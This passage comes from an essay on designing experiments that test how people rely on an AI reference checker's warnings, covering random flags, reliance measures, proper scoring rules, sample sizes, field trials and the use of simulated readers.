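The group without warnings also answers twice. People sometimes change their minds just because someone asks again, and this group shows how much.

The doubtful detail named in the revised warning has to sound equally plausible for correct and faulty references, or the wording would reveal which references are faulty. For 10 of the 30 flagged faulty references, the researchers name a correct detail and put the error elsewhere in the reference, to test whether the warning narrows people's search to the named detail.

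The revised warning adds both the success rate and the evidence to the bare flag. If it does better than the bare flag, the experiment will not show which addition helped. Two more groups, one given the flag with only the success rate and the other given the flag with only the evidence, would show the effect of each.

### Why place flags at random?

A flag can make people look harder even if it contains no information. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. An experiment that compares real flags only with no flags can't separate any such effect from the effect of the flags' accuracy.

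In the random-flag group, the lottery marks 10 of the 50 faulty references and 190 of the 950 sound ones. These flags are right 5% of the time, the same as the base rate, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Both groups with flags read the same instruction, which truthfully says that the program marks some references for a second look. The researchers explain the lottery afterwards.

Suppose participants catch 40% of the errors without warnings, 44% with random flags and 60% with real ones. Drawing attention would then account for 4 points of the gain, and the information in the flags for the other 16. If participants with random flags caught only 33%, the flags would have distracted them from references they would otherwise have doubted. The information in real flags would then have to make up for those 7 points before the flags helped.

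The log-odds weight is undefined for random flags, because the formula would divide by the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The researchers can report the change in belief in percentage points instead. They should not call that change irrational, since participants could not have known that the flags were worthless.

### Does the first question change the second answer?

Most experiments on appropriate reliance ask people for an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. It is the only direct way to see who changed their mind, but answering first may also affect what people do next, and the evidence conflicts on the direction of that effect.

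In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice seldom revised it, and they agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 298 online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Here, by contrast, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high among those who answered before seeing it. The results may differ because the radiologists were experts with a diagnosis to defend, while the online participants were playing a role in a fictional office, but neither team tested this.

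In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study, people who saw the AI's judgment late or only in some cases followed less of its wrong advice, but they also ignored more of its correct advice.

The fifth group shows how asking for a first judgment affects performance in this task. If its participants catch many more or many fewer errors than the others who see the revised warning, the other groups' results apply only to products that also ask for a judgment first. Without first beliefs from the fifth group, the researchers can't calculate individual log-odds weights for it. But because assignment was random, they can use the other groups' average first beliefs about the same references.

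### Accuracy and weight

If 5% of the references are wrong, a participant who keeps them all is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. Researchers should therefore report the share of errors caught separately from the share of sound references kept.

Payment can combine the two. Suppose a right decision earns 5 cents, a wrong one loses 45 cents, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. Deciding then pays, on average, only for someone who is more than 90% sure. Keeping an unflagged reference without looking it up gains 3.75 cents on average, while keeping a flagged one loses 2.5 cents, so participants do best to check the flagged references or admit that they can't tell. If gains and losses were equal, participants would never benefit from admitting doubt, because a person with two options is always at least 50% sure of one.

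The log-odds weight is calculated from a participant's beliefs before and after the warning. A participant who goes from 5% to 15% after a flag has a weight of 1. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, and extreme answers are common. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 14% of first answers were between 96% and 100%. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how to treat answers of 0% or 100%, for example by counting 0% as 0.5%.

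A simpler check, without logarithms, is to average participants' estimates of the probability that a flagged reference is faulty. The average should be 15%, whatever individual participants notice, because 15% of the flagged references are faulty.

### Following the right warnings

A way of presenting warnings can make people's beliefs more accurate on average and still leave them unable to tell true warnings from false ones. The researchers should therefore compare correctly and wrongly flagged references by how often participants look them up and how often they mark them as faulty. If these rates rise equally for both kinds of reference, the presentation has only made people more likely to follow any warning.

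Research on AI advice has several measures of this kind. The older ones are *over-reliance*, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, the rate at which they reject correct advice. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a newer pair. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The newer pair leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the advice influenced the person.

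All of these measures score people by how each case turned out. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that a person can make the best choice given the available information and still be wrong. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose a reader and an assistant disagree about 100 references. On 40 of them, the evidence makes the assistant 90% likely to be right, and on the other 60, only 20% likely. An ideal reader would side with the assistant on the 40, keep their own view on the 60, and be right 84 times. A reader who always kept their own view would be right 52 times, and one who always trusted the assistant would be right 48 times.

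A real reader follows the assistant 50 times, on 30 of the 40 and on 20 of the 60, and is right 64 times. Someone who followed it in the best 50 cases would be right 78 times. The real reader loses 6 right answers by following the assistant too often (84 − 78) and 14 by following it in the wrong cases (78 − 64). Guo and colleagues call these the *reliance loss* and the *discrimination loss*, and divide both by the 32 right answers that the ideal reader gains over the better simple policy. In this example, a notice telling people to trust the assistant less could recover at most 6 of the 20 lost answers, while evidence that helps them see when it is wrong could recover more.

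### Signs of crowding out

No single measure proves that a warning has displaced someone's reasoning, because each has an innocent explanation:

| Measure | Possible sign of crowding out | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each reference | Less time on references without a flag | Faster work with no loss of accuracy |
| Contents pages opened | Fewer pages opened in total | The participant already knew the answer |
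| Independent reasons | Fewer written reasons that go beyond the warning | The warning named the only good reason |
| Errors that the warning does not point to | More of them missed | The participant spent the look-ups on flagged references |
| "I can't tell" | Fewer such answers, but no more correct ones | Bad luck in a small sample |

For the third measure, participants write down their reasons for doubting a few of the references. Assistants who don't know each participant's group then count the reasons that the warning did not supply.

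Behaviour is a better guide to people's effort than their own reports. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants said they used outside sources for 64% of statements but clicked the search link provided for 36%. Reports can overstate effort, but clicks can also understate it, because some participants may have searched in another window.

Missed errors are the most serious sign, but sensible choices about what to look up can also lead to them. A participant who opens all eight flagged references has only seven look-ups left for the other 32. The chance of looking up any one of those falls from 37.5% to about 22%, even if the participant thinks as hard as before. The test should therefore compare missed errors between the groups that see flags, as well as with the group that sees none. Unused look-ups would be stronger evidence than missed errors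 that people had stopped searching.

### Why trust and agreement are poor substitutes

Asking users how much they trust the warnings is a poor substitute for testing how they use them, because stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour. Spillner and colleagues measured both, and the correlation between trust ratings and the rate of agreeing with the AI was 0.25. Differences in stated trust therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust ratings may still help predict whether people will keep using a tool.

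Agreement rates are also misleading because they can be high whether participants ignore the reference checker or follow it blindly. A participant who ignores it and keeps every reference will still agree with it on the 80% that have no flag. One who marks all 200 flagged references as faulty will agree with it completely and wrongly reject 170 of them. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants accepted 73% of the AI's suggestions. Much of this agreement was coincidence, since participants who had answered first switched in only 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

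Campagner et al. (2026) report a similar problem among 330 clinicians in four medical studies. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on them varied. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025) recommend planting errors and recording whether users verify what they read. They add that agreement makes even less sense as a measure for chat assistants, because users may accept one sentence of an answer and reject the next.

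### Paying for honest probabilities

Participants need a reason to report what they believe. Taking away money in proportion to the distance between the stated chance and the truth (1 if the reference is faulty, 0 if it isn't) rewards dishonesty. Someone who believes that a reference has a 15% chance of being faulty expects a distance of 0.255 if they say 15%, but only 0.15 if they say 0%.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment scheme under which people earn the most on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The most common one sets the penalty at the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 15% then expects a penalty of 0.1275 for saying 15%, 0.15 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Saying 15% gives the lowest expected penalty of any answer.

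People who dislike risk may still shade their answers towards the middle to avoid a large loss. The *binarized scoring rule* deals with this by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize:

chance of the prize = 1 − (stated chance − truth)²

Cautious and adventurous people both want the highest chance of the prize, so both should answer honestly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where the prize was $6, Kovach and colleagues told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. They let participants read the formula afterwards, because earlier research had found that explaining it in detail can make people less truthful. The economists Healy and Kagel found very little misreporting on easy questions under this rule, and traced misreporting on hard ones to confusion and mistakes. According to 190researchblog, the online comparison of several methods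 in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* found that such rules do not always produce better data than simply asking people.

When errors are rare, the rule gives people little reason to report their beliefs precisely. Someone who thinks the chance of an error is 2.5% but reports 0% lowers their chance of winning the prize by only 0.06 percentage points. Clear instructions probably matter more than the choice of rule in such cases.

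The program should pay each participant either for their decisions or for one randomly chosen belief. If it paid for both, a participant could mark a reference as faulty, state a low chance of error, and be sure of earning something.

### How many people?

The main comparison is between average beliefs about flagged references with the bare flag and with the revised warning. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

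people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real one. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the study is meant to detect a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (25/5)², or about 392 people per group. Five groups would need 1,960 people. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

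The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. By the same formula, a study of that size with two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

Each participant judges about eight flagged references, and averaging their answers makes the comparison more precise. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the main comparison needs about 152 people per group. Measuring how many errors people catch requires a larger sample because true flags are scarcer. With 392 people per group, each group would judge about 470 references with true flags. That is enough to detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%, but detecting a rise to 55% would require over 1,500 such references per group.

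Showing every participant all the versions would not suit a test of warnings, because someone who has read "15 of 100" will remember it when the bare flag appears. The advantage of this design is that it needs fewer participants. Agarwal and colleagues used it for their five policies and could detect differences of 1.4 points in accuracy.

### What would count as failure?

With five groups and a dozen measures, something will probably improve by chance. The researchers should therefore publish their main comparison before they collect any data, along with the results that would count against the revised warning. It fails if:

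- beliefs about flagged references do not average significantly closer to 15% than with the bare flag;
- participants earn less from their decisions than with the bare flag;
- the results cannot rule out a 10-point fall, compared with the bare flag, in the share caught of the errors that the warning does not point to.

The last condition requires evidence that the warning does not cause harm. Finding no significant fall proves little, because a study can be too small to detect a real harm. Each group judges such errors about 470 times, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, so the study could rule out a 10-point fall.

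If the beliefs of readers who see the bare flag already average 16%, the revised warning cannot meet the first condition. The researchers would then have to conclude that the bare flag did not need fixing, at least for readers who know the base rate.

### Do the warnings come true at the stated rate?

In the experiment, the researchers set the flags to be right 15% of the time, but the developers of a real assistant have to measure the rate. They can take 400 of its "15 of 100" warnings from ordinary briefs and look up each flagged reference. If 60 contain errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 18.5%. With the same error rate in only 100 warnings, it would run from about 8% to 22%.

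The people who look up the references should not know which ones had warnings, or they may search those harder. Mixing in unflagged references prevents this and also shows how many errors the assistant misses. The developers should check each level of confidence separately, because warnings that are right 5% of the time and an equal number that are right 25% of the time also average 15%. They have to repeat the check whenever the model or the kind of document changes.

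### A trial long enough for fatigue

A 40-minute experiment cannot show what happens after hundreds of false alarms. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, and 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. Another review, *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), argues that the field largely neglects realistic decisions.

A field trial should be long enough for users to see many warnings. Suppose an editor handles 50 references a day and the checker flags 6% of them, or three a day. In the earlier example, a user who slowly learned that most flags were wrong stopped checking them after about 50. This editor would reach 50 flags in the fourth week, so a two-week trial would end before the change. A twelve-week trial would produce about 180 flags.

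Some offices would get the bare flag and others the revised warning. In a third set of offices, the software would record its flags without showing them, to measure what editors find unaided. Assigning whole offices keeps colleagues from seeing each other's versions, but it reduces statistical power because people in one office work alike. With 20 editors per office and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial needs nearly twice as many editors as one that assigns them individually.

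With the editors' consent, the researchers plant a few errors throughout the trial and remove any that remain before the brief goes to court. They compare the first weeks with the last. If editors check fewer of the false warnings but as many of the true ones, they have learned to tell them apart. If they check fewer of both, they may be tired of the warnings, or they may have decided that checking isn't worth the time. The errors they miss show how much accuracy is lost when they skip those checks.

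### Simulated readers

Researchers can use language models to simulate participants in a trial run of the study. Thousands of simulated readers cost less than a few hundred real ones. They can expose ambiguous instructions, and their answers let researchers test the analysis before collecting real data.

Simulated readers are a doubtful substitute for the experiment itself. A model does not get bored by the hundredth flag or worry about being blamed for ignoring one, and skipping a contents page does not save it the kind of effort a tired editor wants to avoid. It may also reproduce well-known biases because the experiment resembles ones described in its training data. If it is similar to the model behind the assistant, the two may judge the same references suspicious, which would make the warnings seem more convincing than they are to human readers. Adding more simulated readers narrows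 the margin of error but does not correct any of these problems.

Predictions based on human data are more credible. Agarwal and colleagues predicted accuracy under their five policies to within 1.6 points, but they had first measured how 1,501 people responded to the AI. Simulated readers could be similarly credible if they reproduced the differences between groups in several human experiments that were not in the model's training data. Matching the overall averages would not be enough, because the experiment is meant to show which warning works better.

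A related risk in online experiments is that participants may give the task to a chatbot. Surveys from around the time of the 2024 fact-checking experiment found that fewer than 10% of people on its recruitment site often used chatbots to do their tasks there. That figure is now old, and researchers who recruit online should check for answers that arrive too fast for a person to have read the reference.
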